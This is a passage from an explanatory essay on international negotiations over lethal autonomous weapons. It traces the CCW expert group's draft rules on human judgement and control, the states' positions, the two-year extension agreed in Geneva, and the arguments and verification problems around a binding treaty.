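By the end of 2025, the draft had switched the order of "control" and "judgement". GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", alongside rules that mostly repeat existing law, such as a prohibition on making civilians the object of attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that early in 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move mattered to lawyers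 because a special obligation can add to what the law already requires. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that some delegations still opposed certain concepts in the talks, particularly those related to human control over weapons.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister counted 128 states in the agreement and that the text was not yet public. Sari has since described the text's definition of autonomous weapons. For the rules themselves, the ICRC's (2026) account of the August draft is a useful guide, though negotiators could still change that draft before the group adopted its report.

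That draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. It separately required human judgement and control, with four practical measures, and called for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The first rule would affect the bridge commander most. The commander can anticipate an average of about half a wrongful attack in twelve hours, and can limit that number by closing the road. The ICRC and Sari disagree on whether the law permits a known risk of this size, and the draft rule doesn't settle the question because it refers back to the law.

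States also disagreed about what the agreed text meant, so governments could support it whether or not they wanted new duties. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the text's references to control and human judgement don't create new legal standards or require constant direct control. It added that the text should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

The table shows which decisions each text leaves to people. All of the texts assume that people set the objective. Where a text doesn't mention a decision, the entry is an inference.

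| Rule or proposal | Limits | Individual target | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | People, with no maximum | Machine may choose, usually after senior review | Machine may fire |
| US targeting doctrine, on future systems | Commander | Not reserved | AI may initiate, people monitor |
| Anthropic's condition | Not specified | Not specified | A person decides |
| British policy, 2022 | People | Depends on context | Depends on context |
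| China's paper, 2022 | People | Machine may choose | Machine may fire if people can suspend it |
| August 2026 draft | People must foresee and limit the effects | Machine may choose under human judgement and control | The same |
| ICRC's proposal | People, within strict limits | Machine may choose objects but never people | The same |

### Two more years

In November the states party to the convention met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' text. Support for a treaty had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states made a joint statement at the talks in September 2025. By August 2026 more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where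 decisions need only a majority, supported a call for negotiations.

A majority is not enough to adopt a proposal at the Geneva talks. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, but NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that the conference settled on weaker language. Advocates blamed Russia and the United States, among others.

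Under the compromise, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding instrument is "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of a possible instrument, but a single government can still block the result.

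Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The mine treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. It changed the behaviour of many armies, but in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it because they feared invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure from the start.

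### The case for binding rules, and the American case against

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its legal argument is stronger than it first appears, because serious lawyers disagree about what existing law requires on central questions, including whether a person must verify each target, when an attack begins, and what a commander has to foresee. A treaty could settle those questions before a court has to do so after a massacre, but only if it does more than repeat existing law.

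*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) adds a concern from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that hunt people unless states prohibit such weapons. Criminals would ignore a prohibition, but manufacturers and exporters might comply. This argument is stronger for finished weapons than for parts. A Molniya drone costs about $300, and the computer in the AI-equipped version is an ordinary commercial product.

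Human Rights Watch also argues on moral grounds that a machine that kills people by matching them to a profile violates their dignity, however accurate it is. It adds that governments would use such weapons for domestic policing. The dignity objection applies most clearly to weapons that target people. That may be why many proposals would ban those weapons outright but only restrict weapons that target vehicles, even though vehicles can have people inside.

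The United States argues that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, it says that automated functions for identifying, tracking and engaging targets can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible for guidance, since a bomb that steers itself to the right building is less likely to hit the one next door. Supporting the claim for the choice of target would require comparing machines with people in the same conditions, and no government has published such a comparison. The argument is also at least as good a reason to ban inaccurate weapons as it is to have no new rules.

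American officials have also said that the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. Russia is probably using them already. If the United States gave up weapons that work without a radio link, its forces could be at a serious disadvantage under heavy jamming. But the ICRC's proposal wouldn't require giving them up. It would let them attack warships at sea or tanks on a closed road, and would restrict them mainly where civilians are likely to be, so it would limit an army that expects to fight in towns more than a navy.

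Verifying a treaty is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, as with the Altius. Although investigators in Zaporizhzhia had wreckage and unencrypted code, the public evidence doesn't establish how autonomously the drone operated.

Negotiators could write rules that are easier to check, such as a treaty requirement that every weapon carry a working radio link. Anyone who found the wreckage could see whether it had an antenna, but that would be weak evidence about who chose the target. Limits on time, area and type of target would protect civilians better, but they exist mostly in software and orders that an enemy never sees. Governments could make their forces record each weapon's settings and show them to investigators after civilians die. Russia would probably resist that,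 and so would the Pentagon, which declines to say which weapons it has reviewed.
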